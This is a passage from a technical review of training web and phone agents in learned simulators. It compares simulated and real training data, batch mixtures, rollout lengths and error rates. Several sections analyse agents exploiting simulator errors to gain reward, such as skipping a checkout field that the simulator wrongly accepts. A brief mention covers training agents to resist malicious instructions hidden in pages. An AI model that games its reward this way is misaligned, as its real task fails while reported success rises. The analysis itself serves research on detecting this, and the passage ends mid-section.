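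For web tasks, the paper compares simulated and original data only for training by imitation. Li, Inan and colleagues expanded 668 trajectories from three benchmarks into 15,000 simulated ones. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks from real websites, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 after training on the simulated data and 12 after training on the original data. On WebShop, training on more than 20 times as many trajectories made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.2 with the simulated data and 68.2 with the original data, while the newer Qwen3-8B scored 67.3 with the simulated data and 68.6 with the original data.

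### A search agent trained in invented worlds

Zuo and colleagues made a larger claim for simulation in a different setting, web search. Qwen-AgentWorld is a pair of simulators built from more than 10 million recorded trajectories in seven kinds of environment, including websites, phones, command lines and search engines. The main comparison used a 35-billion-parameter agent, larger than most in this field.

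The researchers built 1,000 fictional worlds for the agent to search. Each had a database with 300 to 500 rows of invented facts, such as a 2029 ranking of smartphones with real brand names and made-up models. Database queries supplied the correct answers, and the questions were then written to match them. The simulator generated search results and pages that fitted the invented facts. The agent couldn't answer these questions from memory, so it had to learn to search. The fictional setting also reduced the risk that it would later mistake an invented search result for a real fact.

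The test was WideSearch, a set of 200 tasks that require an agent to collect information from the real web and arrange it in a table. Its item F1 score combines the accuracy of the cells the agent fills in with the share of the required cells it gets right. The agent started at 34.0% and reached 50.3% with simulated practice, compared with 45.6% when the same starting model trained with a live search engine. Both trained scores come from the first 60 training steps.

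The two agents also came to use their tools differently. Both cut their searches from about 5 per rollout to about 3.5. But the simulator-trained agent called the tool that extracts a page's full text more often, going from 2.5 to 4.0 calls per rollout, while the other agent went from 2.5 to 1.5.

Zuo and colleagues designed the simulator to encourage page extraction. They instructed it to write search snippets that "tease information without fully answering" and to mix relevant results with background material, so an agent trained in the simulator had to open pages to find complete answers. Live search snippets often contained enough information, so the agent trained on them learned to skip the pages.

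The two runs must have differed in their questions as well as the source of their pages, because a live search engine can't answer a question about an invented market in 2029. The second agent's questions may have been easier or less similar to WideSearch. Their answers may also have been less reliable, since the live web changes while an invented database provides a fixed answer key.

In a related experiment, simulation without control instructions barely helped. Zuo and colleagues trained agents to use software tools and tested them on two benchmarks, Tool Decathlon and MCPMark. With ordinary simulation, the Tool Decathlon score fell from 32.4 to 31.5, and the MCPMark score rose from 21.5 to 24.6. With control instructions, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. Zuo and colleagues attribute the weak results of ordinary simulation to the simulator having too little information about the environment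 to respond faithfully.

Their remedy relied on real sessions in which stronger agents had solved tasks with the real tools and a program had checked the results. Zuo and colleagues used those sessions to write each simulation prompt, which included a summary of the databases' hidden contents and the state that counted as success. Even so, scores improved little on the tasks that most resembled web browsing. On the part of MCPMark that uses WebArena sites, the score rose from 33.3% to 38.1%, which would be one extra task out of 21. On the part that uses Playwright, a browser automation tool, the score stayed at zero.

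### Useful teaching or overfitting?

The agent may be extracting extra pages because it learned to open a page when the snippet lacks something it needs, or because it learned to open pages after every search. If the simulator's snippets never contain the whole answer, both rules produce the same behavior and earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the first. The rules lead to different behavior only on the live web, where some snippets are sufficient.

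A simulated shop could cause the same problem. Suppose its product listings never show prices, so the agent learns to open each fax machine's page. In the real shop, the listing already shows the price, $279.49. An agent that opens a page only when information is missing will read the price and move on, but one that opens every page will waste steps on every product. It may still buy the right machine, and in that case the problem won't show up in the success rate until a rate limit or a cap on steps makes the agent fail.

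On WideSearch, opening more pages looks more like a useful habit learned in training, because the agent that did it also filled in the tables better. The real score rose, so this isn't simulator exploitation. But WideSearch favours thoroughness because it requires complete tables, and item F1 doesn't penalize extra calls. The two agents also trained on different questions, so the result doesn't show that the extra reading caused the higher score.

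Developers could find out which rule an agent has learned by sorting real questions by whether the snippets answer them. A well-taught agent would open many pages when the snippets don't contain the answer and few when they do. Developers could also include snippets that contain the full answer in part of the simulated training, and subtract a small penalty from the reward for each page opened. Without the penalty, an agent that opened unnecessary pages would still earn full reward on those questions.

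Real experience can also teach an agent habits that are too narrow. If the live-search agent practised mostly on questions it could answer from snippets, it learned to skip reading the full pages, which WideSearch later required. More varied practice would help in either case, and variety is easier to arrange in a simulator.

### WebWorld's gains on browser tasks

Xiao and colleagues studied agents that click through websites, quite a different task from searching for facts. They built their simulator, WebWorld, from three kinds of session on the open web. Crawlers that chose actions at random produced 293,000 trajectories, agents exploring with goals of their own produced 38,000, and agents working on assigned tasks produced 94,000 successful ones. These total about 425,000. The often-quoted figure of 1.06 million includes other material, such as general chat data and the same sessions converted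 into other page formats.

Generating training tasks for such a simulator is awkward because a request for a particular flight may not match anything on the pages it generates. Xiao and colleagues started with vague goals, such as booking a flight to somewhere at some time. The agent pursued each goal in WebWorld, and a language model then wrote a specific task to fit what had happened. The agent attempted that task, and Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful attempts. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to imitate the resulting 8,000 trajectories.

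| Success rate | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWob++ | 49.4% | 59.3% | 54.9% | 63.2% |
| WebArena, all tasks | 9.8% | 20.7% | 15.1% | 24.3% |
| WebArena, e-commerce | 17.1% | 20.7% | 15.4% | 24.0% |
| WebArena, code hosting | 9.4% | 21.4% | 15.4% | 32.7% |
| WebArena, forum | 5.0% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 21.0% |
| WebArena, other | 18.2% | 17.5% | 18.3% | 17.6% |

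The 8-billion-parameter model gained 9.9 points on MiniWoB++, a collection of short browser exercises, and 10.9 on WebArena. The WebArena gains were large on the forum and the code-hosting site but only 3.6 points on e-commerce. Both models did slightly worse on the remaining tasks.

These comparisons are with the same models before fine-tuning, so they show that simulated data is better than no additional data, but not how it compares with 8,000 real trajectories. Some of the improvement may come from general lessons that any set of successful sessions would teach, such as using the action format correctly or continuing longer before giving up. On WebArena, the smaller model's average rollout did grow from 15.2 to 19.3 steps.

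Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that WebWorld tends to generate overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action. This is the same kind of error as the confirmation page that appears despite the missing phone number. Their training method probably limits the damage, because the agent imitates a fixed set of trajectories and doesn't keep adjusting to whatever the simulator rewards. The set can still include false successes, but the policy can't produce more of them during training.

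### Simulated and real data in similar amounts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, made the controlled comparison that WebWorld lacks. In their project, Word2World, they trained simulators for several text environments, including WebShop and SciWorld, a text-based science laboratory. They then used an agent already trained with reinforcement learning to produce 1,000 successful trajectories in each real environment and 1,000 in its simulator. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate each set.

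The simulated set worked as well as the real set on SciWorld and about as well on WebShop. An agent trained on both sets did best on SciWorld, but it had seen twice as many trajectories, so that result alone doesn't show that mixing is better than adding more data of either kind.

The match is surprising because the simulator itself labeled its trajectories as successes or failures. Another experiment in the paper suggests why this worked. Li, Wang and colleagues had seven commercial models attempt WebShop tasks in a simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real WebShop. On average, 21.8% of attempts succeeded in the simulator and 20.1% on replay, so most of the simulated successes were probably genuine.

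The weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded in 4.9% of its simulated attempts but only 1.0% on replay. So at least four in five of its simulated successes were false, although these percentages represent only a handful of attempts. A filter that works for a competent agent may fail for a weak one, and agents are usually weakest at the start of training. Word2World avoided this problem by collecting trajectories from an already trained agent.

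A little real information also made simulated sessions more successful on replay. GPT-4o succeeded on 29.4% of tasks when it worked directly in the real WebShop, but its simulated sessions succeeded only 56% as often on replay. The simulator couldn't predict which products the shop would list, though it could handle the rest of the session. When Li, Wang and colleagues began the simulation with real search results, that ratio rose to nearly 100%.

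WebSynthesis provides weaker evidence that simulated data can match real data. Its agent trained on about 4,000 simulated trajectories, while the comparison agent, OS-Genesis, trained on 7,400 real ones, although the survey by Li and colleagues describes the agents as equal and the amounts of data as comparable. With three attempts per task, WebSynthesis solved 27 of 134 tasks (20.15%) and OS-Genesis solved 25 (18.66%).

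The WebSynthesis agent also had the advantage of training on real pages, collected by randomly exploring WebArena, before it trained on simulated trajectories. It learned to describe the pages, explain their elements and predict how they change. Gao and colleagues found that the same preparation improved OS-Genesis by 33.4%. If that is a relative gain on the same test, OS-Genesis would reach about 25% and overtake WebSynthesis.

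WebSynthesis's method of reusing pages would also cause errors on shopping sites. To keep its search consistent, it stores each generated page under its web address and reuses it whenever the agent returns. A shopping cart usually keeps the same address after the agent adds an item, so the stored page would still show the old contents.

### The real data behind each result

Each of these methods trains the policy without new real rollouts, but the amount of earlier real data differs enormously.

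| Method | Real data used beforehand | How training identified success | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simia-RL | 76 office tasks with solutions | o4-mini's judgment | Real OfficeBench |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (search) | Over 10 million trajectories for the simulators; real documents as models for the fictional worlds | Answers from the invented databases | WideSearch on the live web |
| WebWorld | About 425,000 browser trajectories for the simulator | A filter for successful attempts | MiniWob++ and WebArena |
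| Word2World | 40,000 trajectories for SciWorld's simulator and 70,000 for WebShop's | The simulator's own prediction | Real SciWorld and WebShop |
| WebSynthesis | WebArena pages for the agent's preparation | A reward model's score | WebArena tasks |

Word2World trained a simulator on 70,000 real WebShop trajectories and then used it to generate 1,000 simulated ones. For a single agent, collecting 1,000 real trajectories directly would take far less real data. Building the simulator makes sense only if it trains many agents or generates much more data, or if developers already have the recordings and can't safely run new sessions.

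The data used to train a simulator can make a large difference to the agent. Zuo and colleagues trained the same agent with two simulators in 4,000 simulated environments based on OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose agents. With the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model, the agent gained 4.3 points on one benchmark and 7.1 on another. With Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model that was not trained as a simulator, it gained 1.3 on the first and lost 0.1 on the second. Simia-RL worked with an off-the-shelf model, but its prompt described every tool in detail, and websites rarely come with such descriptions.

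### Were the real environments given a fair chance?

Simia-RL and Qwen-AgentWorld are the two cases in which simulated practice beat real practice. Both results depend on how well the agent given real practice was trained, and neither paper includes enough detail to judge that. Li, Inan and colleagues describe the settings of the simulated run, but they don't explain in their account of the set-up how the real run reset its files or calculated its rewards. When Zuo and colleagues compare their two runs, they give the starting model and the number of steps, but not the questions or the reward used with live search.

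The same number of training steps can also take different amounts of computing. Every response in the simulated office requires a call to o4-mini, while ordinary office software needs almost no computing to respond. With the same computing budget, the agent trained on real software might have made many more attempts.

Resets matter because GRPO compares attempts that are supposed to start from the same state. If one attempt leaves an event in the calendar, the next may fail because of a scheduling conflict, and training will then discourage actions that were correct. A simulated attempt starts from its prompt, so earlier attempts can't affect it.

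Rewards could also favour the simulator if its judge is more lenient. Under GRPO, the agent learns nothing from a task if a strict program marks all 16 attempts as failures. A more lenient judge might accept three of them, which would give the agent a useful signal even if one of the three was accepted by mistake. Faster learning in the simulator could then come mostly from the judge rather than from the simulated responses.

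Developers could test the proposed explanations by changing the real environments. They could have o4-mini expand OfficeBench's error messages, or shorten live search snippets before the agent sees them. If agents trained this way matched the simulator-trained ones, the simulators' advantage would come from better feedback or harder practice. The remaining reasons to simulate would then be cost and safety.

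## What share of the training batch should be real?

DynaWeb gives the most specific published answer. Its agents did worse than their starting model when every training trajectory was simulated, improved substantially when about 40% were real, and gained little more from higher shares. But the real trajectories all came from experts. Expert trajectories keep an agent close to actions that work on real pages, but they contain no examples of the agent's bad habits failing, so 40% may not be enough to stop an agent from exploiting its simulator.

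### How DynaWeb fills a batch

Ding and colleagues built most of DynaWeb from one collection of real sessions. *NNetNav* (2024) gathered these sessions by letting language models explore websites without human demonstrations, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. DynaWeb's policy starts from that fine-tuned model. Its simulator is a larger open model, GPT-oss-120b, trained on the same sessions to predict how pages change. The sessions also supply the starting pages for simulated rollouts and the expert trajectories for the training batch.

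Each batch contains four tasks with eight trajectories per task. In outline, training works as follows:

1. Take a page from a stored session, either the first page or a later one.
2. Let the policy act and the simulator respond for up to five steps.
3. Ask a model whether the rollout completed the task, and assign a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Replace a random half of the simulated rollouts with expert trajectories.
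5. Update the policy on the mixture.

The later starting pages compensate for the five-step cap. In the fax machine task, five steps from the home page might get the agent only as far as the product page, whereas a rollout that starts at the cart can get as far as placing the order. But all these pages come from stored sessions, so the agent gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

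The update uses group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO. Instead of comparing the new and old policies' probabilities for each token (a small unit of text), GSPO calculates a single ratio for the whole trajectory:

$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $y_i$ is all the reasoning and actions in trajectory i, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. The exponent turns the ratio into a per-token average, so that long trajectories don't produce extreme values. GSPO multiplies the ratio by the trajectory's advantage and, like GRPO, clips the effect of large changes. Ding and colleagues switched off the KL penalty, a common safeguard that penalizes moving away from a reference policy.

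The paper describes the mixture inconsistently. A caption mentions "a small fraction" of real expert trajectories, while the experimental set-up specifies 50%. The introduction lists "real on-policy interaction" as a source of training experience, which would mean fresh real rollouts, but the method section rules out live interaction during training and describes no step that would collect such rollouts.

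### DynaWeb's results

| Success rate | WebArena | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, the starting model | 15.8% | 28.9% |
| WebRL | 26.7% | 32.6% |
| DynaWeb with an untrained simulator | 20.9% | 28.6% |
| DynaWeb | 31.0% | 38.7% |

The most informative comparison is between the trained and untrained simulators. Both were GPT-oss-120b, but only the trained one was fine-tuned on page changes, and Ding and colleagues kept the rest of the training the same. With the untrained simulator, the agent gained 5.1 points over its starting model on WebArena and nothing on WebVoyager. With the trained simulator, it gained 15.2 and 9.8 points. Stored real sessions therefore also helped by training the simulator, and that contribution was large.

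For this comparison, however, the paper gives DynaWeb's WebVoyager score as 35.4%, not 38.7%, and doesn't explain the difference. The plain average of the agent's scores on the 12 sites is 35.1%, closer to the lower figure.

DynaWeb's lead over WebRL is harder to interpret. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B through real practice on WebArena's hosted sites, with new tasks based on the ones it had failed, and reported a 42.4% success rate on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tested the released model on the same benchmark and got 38.8%. Ding and colleagues list it at 26.7% and say they tested on all 812 WebArena tasks, which could explain a lower score. But their site-by-site scores for GPT-4o and the original Llama model are identical to those Qi and colleagues reported for WebArena-Lite. Their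 table therefore seems to mix two sets of tasks, so the 4.3-point lead is weak evidence that DynaWeb's mixture beats real practice.

Training also made the agent worse on one live site, GitHub, where DynaWeb scored 11.2%, compared with 14.1% for its starting model. Ding and colleagues attribute the weak results there to long tasks and rapidly changing pages, though an agent that had learned to exploit the simulator would show the same pattern.

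All of these scores are well below the best for a model of this size. *MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that reached 78.2% on WebVoyager by imitating sessions recorded in real browsers.

### The 40% figure

In a separate experiment, Ding and colleagues varied the share of real expert trajectories in the training batch. Agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to score below the supervised baseline, so reinforcement learning in the simulator had made them worse. When about 40% of the batch was real, agents scored well above that baseline, and further increases brought diminishing returns. The paper shows these results in a chart, with no table of values and no measure of variation between repeated runs.

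A training batch with no real experience isn't always harmful. Li, Inan and colleagues improved an office agent with simulated practice alone, and Xiao and colleagues improved web agents by having them imitate successful simulated sessions. DynaWeb's starting model had already learned from thousands of real web sessions, so a bad simulator could undo more learning than it could in a model with no web training.

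Ding and colleagues interpret the real data as a regularizer, something that stops the policy from drifting towards the simulator's errors. Expert trajectories could also help in a simpler way. GRPO-style training learns only from differences in reward within a group, and an expert trajectory is a guaranteed success. Suppose a group of eight contains four expert trajectories, each with a reward of 1, and four simulated rollouts. The advantages are then:

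| Simulated rollouts that succeed | Each expert trajectory | Each simulated success | Each simulated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | +1.00 | none | −1.00 |
| 2 of 4 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 | none |

When all the simulated rollouts in a group fail, the policy learns nothing from that group unless it also includes expert trajectories. Adding four expert successes gives the policy something to imitate. Hard tasks produce many groups where every rollout fails, so this could account for much of the improvement at 40% even if the simulator were perfect.

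The same arithmetic could explain the diminishing returns. If the whole batch were expert trajectories, every reward would be 1, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would stop learning. Too high an expert share therefore weakens training, however useful real experience is. The leveling-off near 40% may show where extra successes begin to help less, rather than how much real experience is needed to keep a policy from exploiting the simulator's errors.

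### Compounding errors and simulated length

DynaWeb's agents did best when simulated rollouts lasted about four or five steps. Ding and colleagues explain that shorter rollouts don't teach long enough sequences of actions, while longer ones let the simulator's errors build up.

When an action changed only part of the page, the simulator's description of the change was wrong 3% of the time. About 36% of actions loaded a substantially different page, and GPT-5, acting as a judge, found 12% of those predictions completely wrong. The average error rate per step is therefore

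$$0.64 \times 0.03 + 0.36 \times 0.12 = 0.062,$$

or about 6%. More than two-thirds of it comes from actions that load a new page. If errors at different steps are independent, a rollout of n steps avoids all of them with a probability of about $0.938^n$.

| Simulated length | Rollouts without a counted error |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 72% |
| 10 steps | 53% |
| 15 steps | 38% |

The row for ten steps matters because DynaWeb's table of training settings gives a limit of ten steps for both the agent and the simulator, but the paper's text gives five.

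These percentages are rough. The 12% leaves out new pages that were partly wrong, and the simulator made its test predictions from recorded pages. In a rollout it predicts from pages it generated, so one mistake makes the next more likely. On the other hand, some errors don't affect the task, and if errors cluster in a few difficult rollouts, more of the others are correct. The calculation also assumes that errors occur by chance, but training may teach the policy to trigger the ones that raise its reward. The safe horizon limits this exploitation more strictly because it depends on the simulator's worst error instead of its average.

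The share of real data a batch needs also depends on the length of the simulated rollouts. With five-step rollouts and no real data, about 28% of the batch contains a counted error. Replacing 40% of the rollouts with real trajectories reduces this to 17%. With fifteen-step rollouts, a real share of 40% would still leave errors in 37% of the batch, and getting back down to 28% would take a real share of about 56%. A developer who has a more accurate simulator or simulates fewer steps may therefore need less real data. Ding and colleagues varied length and share separately, so their 40% figure applies to one simulator at one rollout length.

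### The share at which an exploit stops paying

How much reward an error brings also matters, because a single error in the batch can ruin an agent if the reward is high enough. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It assumes that the real data in the batch are fresh rollouts, so the policy tries the same behaviors in a real browser as in the simulator.

Suppose that a habit raises the success rate by g in the simulator and lowers it by l in reality. If the real share is ρ, adopting the habit changes the average reward in the batch by

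$$(1-\rho)\,g - \rho\, l.$$

The habit stops paying when this is negative, which happens when

$$\rho > \frac{g}{g+l}.$$

| Habit | Simulated gain g | Real loss l | Break-even real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the phone number empty | 0.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| A moderately harmful habit | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% |
| A slightly harmful habit | 0.30 | 0.02 | 94% |

The first row uses the success rates from the checkout example. Leaving the field empty makes every real order fail, so a modest number of real attempts is enough to discourage it. The third habit causes only one extra failure in 50 real attempts, so almost the whole batch would have to be real before training discouraged it.

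No fixed share of real experience rules out exploitation of the simulator. At a real share of 40%, a habit still raises the average reward if its real loss is less than 1.5 times its simulated gain. At 60%, the loss must be less than two-thirds of the gain. Raising the share removes the most damaging exploits first, but small ones can remain and add up.

The break-even share also depends on how the developer groups attempts. The formula applies when real and simulated attempts share a group. If they are in separate groups, GRPO divides each group's rewards by its own standard deviation. In the checkout example, when half the attempts leave the field empty, this raises the break-even share from 25% to about 33%, because the simulated rewards vary less and dividing by their smaller standard deviation magnifies the differences between them.

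The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the simulator and in the browser, but robotics experiments suggest it may not. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, trained robots on a mixture of real and simulated demonstrations and found that the best policies learned to distinguish the two. The two settings called for slightly different movements, and performance fell when the simulated images were so realistic that the policy could no longer tell them from real ones.

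A web agent might similarly notice that generated pages are shorter or tidier than real ones, and could then skip the phone number only on generated pages. Training would never remove this habit, whatever share of the batch was real. The habit would do no harm in a real shop, but it would waste part of the simulated practice and make the agent's simulated success rate a poor guide to its real one.

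### Why expert trajectories are a weaker defense

An expert trajectory contains no attempt at the exploit, so it contributes no real loss l. In the checkout example, every stored order includes a phone number.

This difference from fresh rollouts can reverse an update. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains four simulated ones. Two fill in the phone number, and one of them succeeds while the other fails because of a typing mistake. The other two leave the field empty and succeed because the simulator wrongly confirms the order. The remaining four attempts are real. If they are fresh, two fill in the field and succeed, and two leave it empty and fail.

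| Real trajectories in the group | Field filled in | Field left empty | Total advantage for filling it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 expert trajectories | 5 of 6 succeed | 2 of 2 succeed | −0.76 |
| 4 fresh real rollouts | 3 of 4 succeed | 2 of 4 succeed | +1.03 |

Half the batch is real in both cases. With fresh rollouts, the update makes the agent more likely to type the phone number. With expert trajectories, it makes the agent less likely to type it, even though all four experts did. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and the empty-field attempts never fail, so the sum of their advantages can't be negative. Adding more expert trajectories to the group would shrink the push towards the empty field without reversing it. Without the typing mistake, all eight rewards would be 1 and the group would have no effect.

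This example is deliberately severe because the exploit always works in the simulator. If it sometimes failed there, perhaps for unrelated reasons, enough expert trajectories could make filling in the field look better on average. But whether they did would depend only on the simulator's rewards and how often expert trajectories appear, not on how much harm the shortcut really does. Expert trajectories would therefore discourage a harmless shortcut just as strongly as one that ruins every order.

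DynaWeb's formula also treats expert trajectories as if the policy had produced them. A standard correction for data from another source divides a trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the source that produced it. When Ding and colleagues apply GSPO to expert trajectories, they divide by the probability under the old policy instead. The ratio therefore starts at 1 even for a trajectory the policy would almost never produce, and clipping limits only how much an update changes that ratio. In practice, the expert part of the batch works like imitation learning, weighted by how well the other trajectories in the group did.

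This kind of imitation is most useful when the stored trajectories are neither too familiar nor too unfamiliar to the model. Qi and colleagues stored successful sessions from earlier in WebRL's training and selected from them based on the probability of each action under the current policy. In the first training phase, using moderately probable actions led to a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 27.9% for the most probable actions, 23.0% for the least probable, and 29.1% for all of them. DynaWeb takes its expert trajectories from data its starting model had already trained on, so many of them were probably very familiar, and the paper doesn't describe selecting among them this way.

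DynaWeb's simulator training data and the expert part of its batch come from the same dataset, so an action missing from the stored sessions is missing from both. *From Word to World* shows how much such gaps can affect a simulator. In the text game SciWorld, a simulator was trained on 4,000 sessions from GPT-4o. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini's sessions in that simulator were replayed in the real game, they succeeded only 49% as often as its direct attempts. The figure rose to 81% when the simulator was trained on the same number of sessions from four different agents.

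Running the agent's own actions in the real environment exposes errors that expert trajectories can't. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) includes a case in which a language model simulator reported a placement that hadn't happened. The session counted as a success in the simulation but failed when the same actions ran in the real environment. A fresh rollout in the real environment adds that kind of failure to the batch with a reward of 0.

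Developers can make expert trajectories a steadier anchor by taking them out of the group. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, trained robots through reinforcement learning in a simulator and added a separate imitation loss on real demonstrations:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The weight β sets how strongly training pulls the policy toward the real demonstrations. Unlike the advantage in a mixed group, this pull doesn't vanish when all the simulated attempts succeed. With 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task, one robot model trained this way averaged 64.0% in real trials, compared with 40.0% for imitation of real and simulated demonstrations and 9.1% for imitation of real ones alone. A second model scored 66.1%, 45.9% and 26.7% in the same three conditions. These scores come from one trained model per condition and task. The real demonstrations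 still contain no failed exploits, but the method could be applied to web agents without any new browser sessions.

### A half-real batch on phones

The closest published test with fresh real rollouts involves phones. *PhoneBuddy* (Tang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent on sessions from real and mock apps, then trained two copies further with reinforcement learning for 50 steps each. One copy did all its rollouts in real apps on physical phones, while the other did half there and half in mock apps.

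| Success rate | Before reinforcement learning | Real apps only | Half real, half mock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in one app | 34% | 54% | 62% |
| Tasks across several apps | 22% | 20% | 18% |
| Tasks in WeChat mini-apps | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| AndroidWorld benchmark | 60.3% | 77.2% | 83.2% |

The first three rows come from 150 tasks on real phones, with people judging the outcome. The half-real agent completed 68 of them and the real-only agent 61. If both agents ran the same number of rollouts per training step, the half-real agent also used half as many sessions on real phones. Performance on tasks across several apps didn't improve, and Tang and colleagues point out that most of the mock tasks stayed within a single app.

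Unlike a simulator that predicts pages, a mock app is a working program, reconstructed from recordings of a real app, so an item in the cart stays there until something removes it. It can still differ from the real app in ways an agent could exploit.

The mock apps also provided more reliable rewards, because a program checked whether each mock task was complete, while a language model judged the real sessions from what appeared on the screen. The half-real agent may have done better because half its rewards were more reliable, not because of mixing real and mock experience. Tang and colleagues conclude that mock training alone isn't enough, but they didn't train a mock-only agent, and they tried only a 50% mixture.

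### Sweeps over the real share in robotics

Robotics researchers have tested mixtures more thoroughly. Wei and colleagues trained a robot to push a T-shaped block into position. They combined 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations with 500 or 2,000 simulated ones and varied the real share from 0 to 100%.

| Real demonstrations | Successes with real data only | Successes with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
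| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | No improvement possible |

Performance dropped sharply as the real share approached zero, so even a little real data was valuable, as in DynaWeb. The best real share depended on how much real data there was. With only ten real demonstrations, a high real share makes the robot train on the same few examples until it overfits. With more demonstrations, the real share can safely be higher. Adding simulated demonstrations improved performance up to a point, after which only more real ones improved it further.

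The share of real data in each batch and the total amount of real data are separate choices. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) defines the mixture as the probability of drawing each example from the simulated set, so ten real sessions could fill half of every batch if training repeated them often enough. Wei and colleagues also found that performance became less sensitive to the share as the simulated dataset grew. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. For DynaWeb, a 40% share could therefore have a different effect with 500 stored sessions than with 50,000.

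The robots in these sweeps learned by imitation, so they had no reward to exploit. The results show how to balance scarce real data against plentiful simulated data, and they apply to a web agent mainly when its training poses the same problem.

For web-like tasks, published comparisons cover only a few mixtures. *From Word to World* tested real and simulated trajectories separately and in two mixtures, one with 500 of each and one with 1,000 of each. It reports that mixing gave the most stable gains on WebShop. Li, Inan and colleagues compared real and simulated datasets of equal size but did not mix them. One version of Chen and colleagues' DreamGym starts real training only in a later phase, so the real share changes during training.

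### Missing controls

Ding and colleagues' experiment replaces simulated rollouts with expert trajectories, so each increase in the real share also reduces simulated practice. Running the same number of simulated rollouts at every share would separate the two effects. Another useful comparison would be to train the starting model further by imitation on the same expert trajectories, for the same number of updates. If this extra imitation training produced most of the gain, the simulator would matter less than it appears to.

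Developers could test whether real pages matter at all by filling the expert half of the batch with successful simulated trajectories from a stronger agent, which would provide the same guaranteed successes in each group. Another easy test would be to restore the KL penalty in a simulator-only run, since that penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point and requires no real data.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) shows that such sweeps are practical at this scale. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO in the household text game ALFWorld, varying the ratio of task attempts to free-exploration rollouts while keeping the training budget and other settings fixed. A ratio of 5 to 1 worked best, and 10 to 1 was slightly worse. A similar sweep over real and simulated web rollouts, repeated at two or three simulated rollout lengths, would show whether 40% is the best setting only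 for DynaWeb.

The most direct way to test whether the agent exploits the simulator's errors would be to replace DynaWeb's expert trajectories with fresh rollouts on WebArena's hosted sites, keeping the real share the same. That would take 16 browser sessions per update, with no risk to anyone's money or data. Developers would also need to measure the agent's success on the same tasks in both the simulator and the browser throughout training. If simulator-only training fails because of exploitation, the simulated score should keep rising while the real one falls, and fresh rollouts should narrow the gap more than expert trajectories do. If both scores stagnate, the simulator's errors are probably acting as noise, and a better simulator would help more than a larger real share.

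## Should real rollouts come throughout training or at the end?

The best published case for leaving real practice to the end comes from DreamGym. In Chen and colleagues' WebShop experiments, agents that trained in DreamGym's simulator and then took 5,000 steps in the real shop mostly beat agents that took 80,000 real steps and never used a simulator. On WebArena-Lite, the real phase made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues didn't try spending the 5,000 steps earlier, so their results show that a late real phase can help, but not that it works better than an earlier one.

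### When each schedule exposes a mistake

Developers can mix real and simulated experience throughout training, so that most updates draw on both, as DynaWeb does with stored expert trajectories. They can also train the policy in the simulator first and finish with real rollouts. A third option is to alternate between long stretches of simulated practice and batches of real rollouts, using each batch to correct the simulator or the policy before the next stretch. Sutton's Dyna loop and *WebEvolver* both return to the real environment in this way.

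Suppose training lasts 100 updates, and at update 40 the agent starts to leave the phone number empty at checkout.

| Schedule | When the habit first fails in a real shop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaving, with fresh rollouts | Soon after update 40 | Each update contains few real rollouts, so simulated rewards can outweigh them |
| Rounds of 25 updates | After update 50 | A habit can spread within a round |
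| Real phase at the end | After update 100 | The habit may be so strong that the agent no longer tries anything else |

Interleaving with expert trajectories doesn't belong in the first row, because those trajectories never contain the habit. One clear advantage of a late phase of real rollouts is that no simulated practice follows it to undo what the policy learned in the browser.

An agent trained in a simulator can still have a lot to correct. *AdvSim2Real* (2026), which trains web agents in a simulator to resist malicious instructions hidden in pages, tested four saved versions of an agent on 150 tasks, with three attempts per task in the simulator and three in a browser. The agent succeeded only in the simulator in 35.6 to 51.8% of the paired attempts, and only in the browser in 0.9 to 2.4%. Random errors would have produced a more even split. Part of the gap comes from a stricter check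 in the browser. The model that judged the simulated attempts also accepted 7.5 to 10.4% of the browser sessions that failed that check.

Some of these mistakes look easy to fix with a little practice in a real browser. The agent often put "press_enter" in the wrong place in a typing command, which the simulator accepted and the browser rejected. But this mistake and other rejected actions were the sole cause of failure in at most 2.9% of attempts. The harder cases were tasks with opposite results in the simulator and the browser. One version of the agent never passed the strict check in the browser on 67 tasks, but it succeeded in all three simulated attempts on 29 of them. Training with GRPO on the attempts at those 29 tasks would have taught the agent nothing in either setting, because every attempt at a task within the same setting earned the same reward.

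### How DreamGym trains an agent

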